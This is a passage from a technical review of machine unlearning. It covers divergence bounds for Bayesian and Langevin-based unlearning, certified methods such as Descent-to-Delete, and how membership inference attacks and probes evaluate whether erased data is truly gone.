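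The 2021 paper also applies an influence function to variational inference, where it adjusts the parameters of the fitted distribution. Suppose the fits are normal with independent parameters, and every standard deviation lies between M₁ and M₂. If λ lists the means and standard deviations, then

KL(unlearned‖retrained) ≤ [2(M₁ + M₂)‖λ_unlearned − λ_retrained‖₁ + ‖λ_unlearned − λ_retrained‖₂²] / (2M₁²)

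Fu and colleagues state this bound in only one direction, but it holds in both, because its right side and each step of the proof stay the same when the two distributions are swapped. Under assumptions like those above, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

This guarantee is better than the one for MCMC but hardly usable. The bound contains the retrained parameters, and the guarantee is relative to a variational fit to the retained data, which can be far from the exact retrained posterior.

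### From the formula to a neural network

Fu and colleagues first tested the shift on 2,000 two-dimensional points in four clusters, using a model that infers the cluster centres. They deleted 400 points from each of two clusters, four points at a time. In their plots, the shifted samples lie close to those from retraining, even with 40 per cent of the data removed.

Because a neural network has so many weights, H is too large to store or invert. The method therefore approximates H⁻¹g with a recursion that needs only products of H with a vector. It multiplies H by a small constant so that its eigenvalues are at most 1, and stops after 64 steps. Stopping early causes the largest errors in directions with little curvature. If the scaled curvature in some direction is 0.001, 64 steps produce only about 6 per cent of the correct shift. Fu, He and Tao tell users of their code repository, *mcmc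 unlearning*, to adjust the scaling until the recursion converges.

Averaging the curvature over the exact posterior has an advantage over the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature at one point. The averaged curvature equals the average outer product of the gradient with itself, so it can never have a negative eigenvalue. The network experiments lost this advantage because they evaluated the curvature at a single sample for each batch of deletions. The theorem does not account for any of these numerical errors.

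### The CIFAR-10 results

Fu and colleagues trained a Bayesian network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. They then deleted either 3,000 or all 5,000 images of one class, 64 at a time. They used two samplers, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to gradient steps on small batches, and stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), which also gives the steps momentum.

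The table shows their averages over five runs with SGLD. They call the "Further sampling" baseline importance sampling, although it consists of running the sampler for another 1,000 steps on the retained data. The last column gives the share of erased images that an attack labels as training data because the model is confident about them.

| Images deleted | Model | Error on erased images (%) | Error on test images (%) | Estimated KL (thousands) | Labelled as training data (%) |
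|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Original | 18.91 | 31.22 | 4,079.51 | 80.11 |
| | Further sampling | 28.71 | 31.77 | 4,228.11 | 72.29 |
| | Shifted | 31.14 | 31.76 | 4,070.59 | 69.21 |
| | Retrained | 46.69 | 31.80 | 0.00 | 51.85 |
| 5,000 | Original | 19.07 | 31.23 | 4,173.23 | 80.62 |
| | Further sampling | 54.05 | 33.25 | 4,342.04 | 46.49 |
| | Shifted | 73.96 | 34.81 | 4,151.34 | 26.64 |
| | Retrained | 100.00 | 36.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

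The shift brought the model's behaviour closer to that of a retrained model. With 3,000 images deleted, it closed 44 per cent of the gap in error on the erased images and 39 per cent of the gap in the attack's result. With the whole class deleted, it closed about two thirds of each gap. The retrained model's score, rather than 50 per cent, is the right baseline for the attack, because the attack's "accuracy" here counts only erased images.

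A lower attack score does not always mean a model is closer to the retrained one. On Fashion-MNIST, with SGLD and 4,000 images deleted, the attack labelled 10.86 per cent of the erased images as training data for the original model and 16.12 per cent for the retrained one. Shifting the samples lowered the original model's figure to 10.36 per cent, slightly further from the retrained model's.

### Four million nats

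The estimated divergences are much harder to interpret. The column heading in the original table reads "×10³", which could mean that the values are in thousands or that someone multiplied them by a thousand for display. The estimation method resolves this ambiguity. Fu and colleagues drew 100 samples from each of the two distributions and compared distances between nearest neighbours. For each unlearned sample, an estimator of this kind divides the distance to a near neighbour among the retrained samples by the distance to a near neighbour among the other unlearned samples. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio and multiplies the average by the number of parameters.

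If the inputs are 32 pixels wide and the convolutions use no padding, the CIFAR-10 network has about 726,000 parameters and the Fashion-MNIST network about 62,000. If the values are in thousands, the estimate for the original SGLD models is between 5.6 and 5.7 nats per parameter on both datasets when part of a class is deleted, as one would expect if it were proportional to the number of parameters. On that reading, the shift lowered the estimate by 0.2 per cent, from about 4,079,510 to 4,070,590 nats.

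At face value, 5.6 nats per parameter means the nearest retrained sample was typically about 275 times as far away as the nearest sample from the same model. Each set of samples formed a tight cluster, far from the other. If the method shifted every sample by the same vector, distances within the cluster did not change, so the fall of 8,920 nats means the distance to the retrained cluster shrank by about 1.2 per cent.

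It is unclear how much of the remaining distance is due to the deleted images. Two runs of a sampler on the same data can end in different places, and comparing two independently retrained models would have measured this difference. The zeros for the retrained models cannot serve as this baseline, since they presumably come from comparing each model with itself.

The estimate for further sampling suggests another problem. It went up, even though that method targets the retrained posterior and should approach it with enough steps. One possible reason is that the sampler's steps get smaller over time, so later samples cluster more tightly. That raises the ratio of distances even if the two clusters are no further apart.

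The 100 samples are also too few for an accurate estimate in so many dimensions. For two normal distributions over 726,000 parameters with the same covariance and a true divergence of 100,000 nats, an estimator like this would return about 47,000. The method can also overestimate the divergence. Fu and colleagues fix the pretrained network from which both models start, estimate the divergence for each starting point and average the results. They prove that the average of the true divergences is at least as large as the divergence between the overall distributions, so the overall divergence might be much smaller.

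With SGHMC and 3,000 images deleted, the divergence estimate for the original model is 0.00. This cannot be right, because it would mean that the original model already matched the retrained one, and the original model's error on the erased images was 18.83 per cent while the retrained model's was 45.83. It would also mean that the shift raised the divergence to 4,137,040 nats. The conference version of *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference* has the same zero, which looks like a missing value or a copying error and leaves no before-and-after comparison for that setting. With 5,000 images deleted, the SGHMC estimate fell from 4,233,950 to 4,212,630 nats, or by 0.5 per cent.

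These estimates do not support a small ε. They are consistent with the shift moving the samples slightly closer to the retrained ones, as the errors on the erased images also indicate.

### The gap that remains

In an appendix, Chien and colleagues review four Bayesian unlearning papers and find that only one, which their reference list shows to be *Bayesian Inference Forgetting* (2021), offers any guarantee in terms of KL divergence. They object that its bound runs in only one direction, which makes it "fail to be directly connected to the differential privacy", and add that a reasonably tight conversion to differential privacy also needs the higher Rényi orders. The objection applies equally to the 2022 theorem, which bounds the same direction. It is slightly too harsh for the variational theorem, whose bound holds in both directions, but that theorem still lacks higher orders and computable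 constants.

Later Bayesian work has not closed this gap for approximate posteriors. The exact method of Quan and colleagues leaves no divergence to bound, but it applies only to a ridge regression layer. Montcho and colleagues give no way to bound an approximation's error without knowing the exact target. No published method appears to start from an approximate posterior and give a two-sided bound that an operator can compute.

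Such bounds exist for noisy gradient descent. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) explicitly bounds the Rényi divergence in terms of the step size, the noise and the number of unlearning steps. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses Descent-to-Delete and Langevin unlearning as baselines with a certified (ε, δ) guarantee against retraining. Neither method is designed to reproduce an exact Bayesian posterior.

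## Sampling methods that do carry a privacy guarantee

In some models, the randomness of a posterior sample is enough by itself to hide a deleted record. In others, the operator can keep running the sampler on the retained data and prove how quickly the evidence of the deleted record fades.

### One draw from an exact posterior

As in the regression with a restricted slope, limiting how much the erased record's log-likelihood can vary also limits the log-ratio between the full and retrained posteriors. If the log-likelihood lies between −B and B at every θ, an operator who ignores the deletion request and releases one draw from the full posterior satisfies (2B, 0)-unlearning, in both directions and for every dataset.

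This argument comes from work on differential privacy. *Robust and Private Bayesian Inference* (Dimitrakakis et al., 2014) showed that posterior sampling is private if the log-likelihood changes smoothly with the data. *Privacy for Free* (Wang, Fienberg and Smola, 2015) proved a version for bounded log-likelihoods, and *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling* (Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri, 2017) extended the analysis to Rényi divergences.

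The protection can be weak. If a classifier always gives the true label a probability of at least 1 per cent, the log-likelihood of a record lies between −4.6 and 0, so the bound gives ε = 4.6 for one draw and 46 for ten. To reach ε = 1 with one draw, the operator can raise the likelihood to the power 0.22 before sampling. Each record then has about a fifth of its original weight in the posterior, so the posterior is wider.

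Chien and colleagues prove a related bound for distributions proportional to exp(−f(θ)/σ²), where f is the average loss over n records. If replacing a record changes its loss by at most F, the Rényi divergence between the distributions before and after the replacement is at most 2F/(σ²n) at every order. Setting σ² = 1/n gives the Bayesian posterior, for which the bound is 2F regardless of n. Larger datasets tighten the bound only if the operator samples from a flatter distribution than the posterior.

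### Privacy before the chain converges

These results assume an exact draw, but a sampler only approaches the posterior. *Can Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Provide Differential Privacy for Deep Learning?* proves that the privacy loss can grow without limit partway through a run, however private an exact posterior draw would be. Earlier guarantees covered only the first steps of a run and the period close to convergence. This is a serious gap for neural networks, because nobody can normally show that the sampler has converged.

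The example with 100 observations shows how this can happen. Suppose the operator runs Langevin dynamics with a step size of 0.001. Each step multiplies the distance from the centre by 0.9 and adds normal noise of variance 0.002. Without the deleted record, the factor is 0.901. If both chains start at 1,000, their means after ten steps are 348.7 and 352.5. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the means are 40 standard deviations apart and one sample is enough to tell whether the record was there. After convergence, the means are only half a standard deviation apart. The record's value hardly matters, since a record of value 0 would also have changed how fast the chain approaches the centre.

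### Langevin unlearning

Chien and colleagues control this gap by limiting how far the parameters can go and how strongly any record can pull on them. Training repeats the update

θ_{t+1} = Π[θ_t − η∇f(θ_t) + √(2ησ²) W_t]

where η is the step size, W_t is standard normal noise and Π moves the parameters back into a ball of fixed radius whenever they leave it. To unlearn, the operator swaps the full data for the retained data in f and continues with the same update.

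In the example with 100 observations, a converged chain that continues on the 99 retained records closes about a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. By the formula for normal distributions with equal variance, the ε for one draw at δ = 0.00001 falls from 2.5 to 0.84 after ten steps and to 0.30 after twenty. The chain does not converge to the exact retrained posterior, because steps of finite size leave its variance about 5 per cent too large. The guarantee of Chien and colleagues is relative to the same sampler's output on the retained data, and that output has the same bias.

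Their proof has two parts. The first bounds the Rényi divergence between the models trained on the old and new datasets, which is the gap that unlearning has to close. Suppose the loss is smooth, with curvature of at least m, and the gradient of each record's loss has length at most M. If the datasets differ in S of their n records, the divergence of order α is at most

ε₀(α) = 4αS²M²/(mσ²n²)

in both directions. This bound holds after any number of training steps, so it also covers the period before convergence. In the chain that started at 1,000, a record's gradient grew with the distance from the centre, which the limit M rules out.

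The second part shows that K unlearning steps reduce the divergence to at most

ε₀(α) · exp(−2σ²ηK/(αC))

where C is the log-Sobolev constant of the target distribution ν. It is a number for which

KL(ρ‖ν) ≤ (C/2) · E_ρ‖∇ log(ρ/ν)‖²

holds for every distribution ρ. The right side measures how steeply the log-ratio of the two densities varies. Added noise flattens this variation, and the steeper it is, the faster the divergence falls. A small C means that ρ cannot be far from ν without a steep log-ratio, so the noise always makes progress. For a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, C is that variance. If ν has two distant peaks, C is enormous, because ρ can put the wrong share of probability in each peak while the log-ratio stays flat within both.

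With strong convexity, Chien and colleagues can set C = 2σ²/m, which simplifies the exponent to −ηmK/α. The rate does not depend on the number of parameters. They define neighbouring datasets by replacing records rather than removing them, so their experiments overwrite each erased record with random features and a random label.

### One deletion and a hundred

Their MNIST experiment trains logistic regression on 11,982 images to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. The constants are m = 0.012, M = 1 and η = 3.8, and δ is 1/n, or about 0.00008. The values in the table come from the formulas with σ = 0.03 and the best order α for each conversion to (ε, δ).

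| Records deleted | Initial bound ε₀(α) | ε with no unlearning steps | Steps needed for ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0026α | 0.31 | 0 |
| 100 | 25.8α | 57 | About 2,000 |

The training noise already provides the guarantee for one record, but ε₀ grows with the square of S, so it is 10,000 times as large for a hundred records. The bound decays exponentially but slowly, because the conversion requires an order of about 11.6, and at that order each step lowers the bound by only 0.4 per cent.

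Two thousand steps is a fifth of the 10,000 that Chien and colleagues allow for retraining, but with the same constants, retraining by plain gradient descent from zero comes within a millionth of the best retrained weights in about 350 steps. This retraining satisfies every definition of unlearning because it never uses the erased records. Chien and colleagues start retraining from weights drawn around 1,000 to represent a start far from the solution, although the length of the best weight vector here is at most 11.

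The formulas can also cover a nearly Bayesian sampler. Setting σ² = 1/n makes the target approximately the ordinary posterior, and the approximation improves with smaller steps. With this setting, ignoring one deletion request for the MNIST model gives an ε of 1.05. This depends on a strong prior, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for each weight. With a standard deviation of 1, the bound would be about 16.

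### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Chien and colleagues compared their method, Langevin unlearning, with Neel and colleagues' Descent-to-Delete, which adds noise only once, at the end. For CIFAR-10, they trained logistic regression on features from a pretrained network. When deleting one record in a single step, Langevin unlearning was more accurate than Descent-to-Delete at every ε from 0.1 to 5 and nearly matched retraining, even though Chien and colleagues let Descent-to-Delete keep precise, unpublished parameters, which weakens its guarantee.

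The Langevin method's advantage comes from leaving less noise in the weights. On MNIST with ε = 1, Descent-to-Delete needs noise with a standard deviation of 1.89 on each weight after one step and 0.29 after five. Under the Langevin formulas, the standard deviation is at most about 0.09. But the single unlearning step contributes almost nothing to this result, because it lowers the Rényi bound by roughly 0.2 per cent, so the experiment in effect compares private training with adding noise after training.

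For 100 deletions with ε = 1, both methods kept roughly 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 98 per cent on CIFAR-10. Langevin unlearning with σ = 0.03 used 40 per cent fewer steps than Descent-to-Delete when it removed records in batches of 20. With batches of 5 it could need more computation than Descent-to-Delete, because its accounting for successive requests is loose.

### Requests that keep arriving

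After the first request, the operator starts from a model that has only approximately forgotten the earlier records. Chien and colleagues account for the leftover error with a version of the triangle inequality for Rényi divergences. For request s, it gives

ε_s(α) ≤ exp(−ηmK_s/α) · (α − ½)/(α − 1) · [ε₀(2α) + ε_{s−1}(2α)]

The right side evaluates the previous bound at twice the order, that bound depends on the one before it at four times the original order, and so on. Unlearning steps have little effect at high orders. For the MNIST model with σ = 0.03, keeping ε at 1 while deleting one record per request takes one step for each of the first two requests, then about 25, 320 and 410 steps for the next three. In the long run, each request takes about 79 more steps than the one before.

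*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (October 2026) measured this growth using a regularised logistic regression trained on 279,306 images of handwritten digits from 2,480 writers, with ε = 0.5 and retraining counted as 610 steps. For single-image requests, Langevin unlearning needed one step for each of the first two requests, but more steps than retraining from the third request on. The fiftieth request took 24,681 steps, and all fifty together took as many steps as 1,053 retrainings. Increasing the noise tenfold delayed the point at which retraining took fewer steps from the third request to the tenth.

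Langevin unlearning did far worse when deleting all of one writer's images, which numbered between 94 and 129. Each request needed between 12,781 and 14,342 steps, equivalent to more than twenty retrainings, so the method completed none within a budget of ten retrainings. Descent-to-Delete needed 339 to 349 steps per writer, which is still more than half a retraining.

These step counts reflect the proof more than the algorithm. In *Stochastic Gradient Langevin Unlearning*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyse nearly the same update by tracking the largest possible distance between the two sets of parameters. Distances obey the triangle inequality, so the order does not double with each request. In the MNIST example with 100 deletions, the two models start at most 1.39 apart, and each step shrinks this distance by 4.6 per cent. Comparing the remaining distance with the noise added during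 these steps gives ε = 1 after about 90 steps instead of 2,000, so unlearning takes meaningfully less computation than retraining.

This analysis also allows updates on small batches of data. In the paper's experiments, the method reached accuracy similar to the baselines' under the same privacy constraint, with 10 per cent of their gradient computations when using the full data and 2 per cent when using small batches. However, the argument requires convexity. The October comparison did not include this method.

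*Counterfactual Certification* also proposes changing what the operator has to prove. The usual reference is a model retrained without any of the records deleted so far. The alternative compares each release with a run in which only the current person's data were absent from the start and all earlier deletions happened as they did. The method needed five steps per request for single images and matched the two older methods' accuracy of 88.5 per cent. However, its separate certificates do not combine into one guarantee against full retraining, and they assume that people decide independently to leave. When the researchers split the records of one artificial worst-case writer into eight separate requests, an attack detected that writer at about three times the certified level.

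### Neural networks

The theorems of Chien and colleagues also cover non-convex losses, but they state that the bound is "not tight enough to be applied in practice". Without convexity, their limit on C contains the factor

exp(4(R + ηM)²/(2ησ²))

where R is the radius of the ball that holds the parameters. With the step size and noise of the MNIST example and R = 1, this factor exceeds 10^5,800, and the guaranteed number of steps grows in proportion to it. The theorem shows that a finite number of steps is enough, which is a result of principle only.

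Koloskova and colleagues avoid the log-Sobolev constant by limiting the length of the starting weights to C₀ and of each gradient to C₁, and adding Gaussian noise at every step. Two runs that start from different weights begin at most 2C₀ apart, and C₁ limits how much further apart they can move. Hiding the whole initial distance at once would take far too much noise, with a standard deviation of about 194 on every weight for C₀ = 20, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. Spreading the noise over many steps reduces the amount per step, and a penalty that shrinks the weights helps further.

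They tested the method on networks with about 4,000 parameters for MNIST and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, deleting a random tenth of the data. The guarantee required fewer than 100 noisy steps, and they then trained normally on the retained data. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 40 per cent accuracy in 10 passes over the data, while retraining took 18. It reached 50 per cent in 23 passes, while retraining took 30. The savings were smaller with a small non-convex classifier on top of a pretrained network, where the method took 32 passes to reach 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100 and retraining took 34.

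It is unclear how much of the original model survives in these experiments. In the one run whose settings Koloskova and colleagues report in full, the penalty halves the weights at every step, so after 30 steps the original weights have shrunk by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy fell almost to zero, then recovered quickly. They attribute the recovery to information the network had retained, but with these settings the noisy steps may instead have produced a better starting point than the usual random one.

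### Less noise for ordinary records

All of these methods add enough noise for the worst possible record, although most people's records have much less influence. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, fit the noise to the record that someone asks to delete. During training without noise, the operator keeps one running total per record:

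N_i ← cN_i + η‖gradient of record i's loss‖

where c is the factor by which each step shrinks distances. This total bounds how far the record can have moved the final parameters. On a deletion request, the operator runs K noisy steps on the retained data, with noise in proportion to c^K N_i. The operator can compute the certificate without retraining, although it covers only one dataset and one request. Their definition states the bound in one direction, but the normal distributions in the proof give both.

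In their main experiment, Benarroch and colleagues use ridge regression, trained on 38,400 image patches, to predict distances in photographs of rooms. The training is itself noisy, which makes the gradients random, so they use high-probability bounds. So far they can derive these bounds only for ridge regression. A typical patch needed one-eleventh of the noise required to cover every patch, and 98.9 per cent of patches needed at most half. At ε = 0.1, the prediction error was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they examined, compared with 5.4 metres for Langevin unlearning. One remaining weakness is that the noise level depends on the deleted record, so publishing it reveals something about that record. They calculate the size of this leak separately.

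The erased data can also speed up the optimisation. Van Waerebeke and colleagues note that certified gradient methods that use only the retained data are slower than retraining when the operator wants a very small error, which agrees with the calculation for 100 deletions above. At the original optimum, the gradients of the retained and erased data cancel exactly. Their method uses this to build a correction that averages to zero but makes single-record gradients much less noisy. The final parameters are closer to the retrained ones, so the operator can add less noise. The proof requires strong convexity and a starting model that is exactly optimal.

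### When the retained data are gone

An operator may no longer have the retained data. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, replace them with a surrogate dataset that resembles the original. They estimate the curvature of the loss from the surrogate, take one Newton step away from the erased records and add normal noise. The noise grows with the total variation distance between the two data distributions, which they bound by

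√(1 − exp(−KL(surrogate‖original)))

This KL divergence compares distributions of data, not of models. A bound in one direction is enough here because it only determines how much noise to add, and the noise then protects in both directions.

The divergence is hard to estimate without the original data. Basaran and colleagues generate artificial inputs from the trained classifier and train a second network to distinguish these from the surrogate inputs. If the second network is imperfectly trained, it tends to underestimate the divergence, and the operator then adds too little noise. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens when the divergence is estimated. They also tune the constants that describe the loss instead of proving that they hold. In one CIFAR-10 test, their method reached 76.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.2 for retraining, but similar accuracy does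 not show that the noise was sufficient.

### What the guarantees cost

Variational unlearning and MCU need only the erased data and a stored approximation to the full posterior. The certified methods require more, and what they require varies by method.

| Method | Data needed for unlearning | Original training | Condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact posterior draw | None | Exact sampling | Bounded log-likelihood |
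| Langevin unlearning, Chien and colleagues | Retained | The same noisy updates | Smooth, bounded gradients, and in practice strongly convex |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Retained | Any | None, because the operator clips weights and gradients |
| Benarroch and colleagues | Retained and erased | Gradient descent without noise, or with noise for ridge regression | Smooth and convex |
| Van Waerebeke and colleagues | Retained and erased | Any that reaches the optimum | Strongly convex, smooth, bounded gradients |
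| Basaran and colleagues | Surrogate and erased | Any that reaches the optimum | Strongly convex, smooth, bounded gradients |

A privacy guarantee therefore does not always require noise during training. Most of the methods do need a limit on how strongly a record can pull on the parameters, which many Bayesian models lack. In the example with 100 observations, the pull of a record equals its distance from θ, which can be arbitrarily large. Clipping the pull at 3 makes the record of value 5 count like one of value 3 and moves the centre of the full posterior from 0 to −0.02. The guarantee then applies to this altered model, not to the one originally specified.

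## What tests on a finished model can show

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) note in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that developers of unlearning methods without a formal guarantee usually rely on experiments instead. A test can show that unlearning has failed. If the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one in every test, whether that is enough to show success without a theorem depends on what the tests measure and on who might later examine the model.

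### Accuracy on the erased data

The simplest test measures how accurately the model classifies the erased records. If the operator deletes a whole class, accuracy should be zero, because a retrained model has never seen that class and cannot predict it. If other members of the class remain, a retrained model still classifies most of the erased records correctly. Hsu and colleagues deleted half the images of one class from CIFAR-10, and their retrained model classified 90.5 per cent of the deleted images correctly. Two of the methods they tested reduced this to 39 and 34 per cent. A developer who aimed for low accuracy would have ranked these two methods first, although their accuracy was the furthest from the retrained model's.

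Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. Hsu and colleagues tested NegGrad+, a method that raises the loss on the erased images while lowering it on the rest. The resulting model differed from the retrained model by an average of 2.7 percentage points across four measures. But it needed only one pass of further training to fit the erased images, while the retrained model needed about 17.

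### Predictions and parameters

Much of the evidence for Bayesian unlearning comes from comparing predictions. The inequality of Nguyen and colleagues shows that a KL bound on the parameters also applies to predictions. The reverse does not hold, because calculating a prediction can discard information that identifies a deleted record.

The unknown mean in the example with 100 observations can also be written as the sum of two parameters, a + b, where a has a flat prior and b has a standard normal prior. The data carry information only about the sum, so after retraining a + b follows N(−0.0505, 0.0101) and b independently follows N(0, 1). Suppose an unlearning method reproduces the distribution of the sum exactly but leaves b with the distribution N(5, 0.0001), independent of the sum. Predictions depend only on a + b, so the predictive divergence is zero, however many predictions an outsider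 requests. But KL(unlearned‖retrained) is 16.6 nats, and anyone who reads b from a single draw of the parameters learns the deleted value, 5, to within about 0.02.

In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove that for any neural network, one can build another that gives identical outputs on every input and whose last hidden layer also contains all the features of the original network. The construction adds the old features to that layer and connects them to the output with zero weights. Any score calculated from outputs is therefore the same for both networks. A developer can also pass a class-deletion test by removing the class's output unit, which reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

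Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 14 methods to make a small network forget the digit 3 and compared the results with five networks retrained without that digit. Almost every method reduced accuracy on 3s to 0.6 per cent or less. The researchers then used linear probes, which are simple models that test whether the deleted class can be identified from a layer's features. No approximate method stayed within the range of the retrained networks on every probe. Some left more information about the class in the hidden layers than retraining would, and others left less.

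Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) had proved a similar theorem a few months earlier in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They deleted one class from a CIFAR-10 network and compared its hidden features for the deleted images with those of ten retrained networks, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. Another retrained network scored 0.80 and the original network 0.58. Two unlearning methods, SCRUB and Amnesiac, reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero and kept accuracy on the other classes at about 98 per cent or higher. They scored 0.52 and 0.09, so by this measure both produced features less similar to those of the retrained networks than the original network's features were.

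Examining hidden layers makes a test stronger, but it does not prove that the information is gone, because the information may be in a form that the chosen probe cannot detect. Yong and colleagues therefore count a model outside the range of retrained networks as a failure, but do not certify a model inside it.

In some models, the outputs determine the parameters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that in ridge regression on *d* known features, the predictions for *d* linearly independent inputs determine every weight. An operator could fully check a deletion this way, but exact deletion is already easy in these models.

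### Measuring the divergence between parameters

Inspecting the released parameters does not show whether the operator unlearned the data either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite Thudi and colleagues (2022) and *Verification of Machine Unlearning Is Fragile* (2024) for this point. In the original one-parameter example, a released value of −0.05 is only 1.13 times as likely if the operator retrained the model as it is if the operator ignored the request. Unlearning is a property of the distribution that produced the value, and a single value provides little information about that distribution.

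An operator could instead produce many models and estimate the divergence. Hayes and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, because many retrained and unlearned models are needed to average out the randomness of training.

The number of models needed grows with the number of parameters. Suppose the unlearned and retrained models follow the same normal distribution, with a known covariance, and the operator estimates the distance between their means from n models of each kind. With d parameters, chance alone produces an average estimated divergence of d/n nats, with a standard deviation of √(2d)/n. For the 650 random weights in Nguyen and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST network and 100 models of each kind, the estimate would average about 6.5 nats, although the true divergence is zero.

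The operator can subtract the 6.5 nats, but a random error of about 0.36 nats remains. This is 18 times the 0.02 nats that would suffice for (1, 0.00001)-unlearning between normal distributions with the same covariance. Reducing the error to 0.02 nats would take about 1,800 retrained models and 1,800 unlearned models.

This calculation assumes that the operator knows the shape of both distributions. Without that knowledge, no finite sample can put an upper limit on the divergence. Suppose one in a thousand unlearned models produces some revealing output, and none of 1,000 retrained models does. The probability of that output under retraining could be one in 10,000 or zero. If it is zero, KL(unlearned‖retrained) is infinite. To be 95 per cent confident that even a single event, specified in advance, has a probability below 0.00001, the operator would need about 300,000 independent models in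 which it never occurs.

### Membership inference attacks

In a membership inference attack, the attacker guesses whether a record was in a model's training data. In tests of unlearning, the attacker tries to distinguish records the model has unlearned from records it was never trained on.

A successful attack gives a lower limit on the privacy loss. Suppose an attacker sees one model, which is equally likely to be unlearned or retrained, and makes both kinds of error equally often. If the attacker is right 78 per cent of the time, then ε must be at least log(0.78/0.22), or 1.27, when δ is negligible, and the KL divergence must be at least 0.71 nats. An attacker who is right 55 per cent of the time shows only that ε is at least 0.20 and the divergence at least 0.02 nats. The true values could be far higher, because a weak attack gives low limits whether or not the method works. Developers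 also have little incentive to build a strong attack. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that people who evaluate unlearning, unlike real attackers, want the attack to fail.

Hayes and colleagues show how much the choice of attack matters. They trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each network forget 40 different sets of 200 images, all from one class. They first used a common attack that applies one rule to every image. It was right more than 78 per cent of the time without unlearning and less than 55 per cent of the time after the two best unlearning methods, which looks like a large reduction in risk.

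Using the same confidence threshold for every image works poorly because some images are much easier to classify than others. For example, a network might be 99 per cent confident about a typical dog whether or not it trained on the picture. For an unusual dog, its confidence might be 40 per cent if it never trained on the picture and 70 per cent if it trained on the picture and then unlearned it. A threshold of 55 per cent would correctly identify the unusual picture as training data, but it would also label every typical dog as training data, including those the network never trained on.

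Hayes and colleagues therefore built a separate attack for each image. They recorded the correct-label confidence of 128 networks that had learned and unlearned the image and 128 that had never trained on it. They rescaled these confidences, fitted a normal distribution to each group, and checked which distribution better matched the network under attack. This attack was significantly stronger. It also revealed large differences between images, and some methods protected certain erased images at the expense of others. After unlearning with either of two leading methods, more than half of the training images that nobody had asked to delete became easier to identify.

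An average over records can hide such differences. If an attack identifies 10 of 1,000 erased records with certainty and does no better than chance on the rest, its average accuracy is 50.5 per cent. The predictive divergences that Nguyen and colleagues report are also averages over records, so they can hide these differences too.

The result also depends on which models the attacker has. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried the per-image attack on ridge regression models from which they had deleted records exactly. The attack did no better than chance with only the new model. When it could also use the old model, it ranked a random deleted record above a random other record about 95 per cent of the time for batches of 250 deletions, and almost always for single deletions.

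### Inputs near the erased records

A test also covers only the inputs that the tester tries. Hsu and colleagues tested inputs close to the erased images by adding small random noise to each image 100 times. They counted how often the unlearned and retrained models still gave the correct label, and they call the ratio of the two counts residual knowledge. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognises the altered image more often than the retrained one.

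The table shows the share of erased images with a ratio above 1. The first row is for a method that treats the network as approximately linear, applied to a small five-class dataset. The second is for noisy gradient descent on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | No noise | Noise of size 0.013 | Noise of size 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 0% | 11% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

The zeros presumably exclude images that the retrained model got wrong, because the ratio would then have a zero denominator. The other figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's ratio to 1 by definition, but a second model retrained from a different random start would also recognise some altered images more often than the first. Only a larger difference than that would be evidence that the deleted data still affects the model.

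They also prove that an unlearned and a retrained model will sometimes disagree on nearby inputs even if the method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning. The theorem assumes that the two models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs, and the probability it guarantees is tiny, at most 0.003 per cent for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. An (ε, δ) bound on the released parameters still limits what an outsider can infer from altered images, because the model's responses are computed from those parameters. Such a bound covers every input, which no list of test inputs can do.

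### A guarantee for outputs only

If outsiders see only predictions, an operator might settle for a theorem about those. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, prove bounds of this kind. They fit two simple statistical models, p̂ to the full data and p̂_r to the retained data, and use the difference between them to correct the original classifier f:

log q(y|x) = log f(y|x) + η [log p̂_r(y|x) − log p̂(y|x)] + constant

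Here q gives the corrected probability of label y for input x, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose f gives a label a probability of 0.9 when the ideal value is 0.6, and the two simple models give 0.8 and 0.5. With η = 1, the corrected probability is 0.69, and KL(ideal‖corrected) is 0.02 nats, compared with 0.31 nats for KL(ideal‖f).

The main theorem states that, for every η up to a limit the operator can estimate from data, KL(ideal‖corrected), averaged over inputs, is no larger than before the correction, provided that p̂_r is on average closer to the ideal than p̂ is. The ideal is the true distribution of labels in the retained data, which even a retrained network only approximates. The operator can check the condition only on the retained data, and if the condition fails there, the method leaves the classifier unchanged.

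This bound is weak, since an operator who ignores the request also satisfies it. A second theorem limits the remaining divergence, but the limit includes the errors of the original classifier and both simple models, all measured against unknown distributions. Dine and Furon state that their bounds are "not per-example privacy guarantees".

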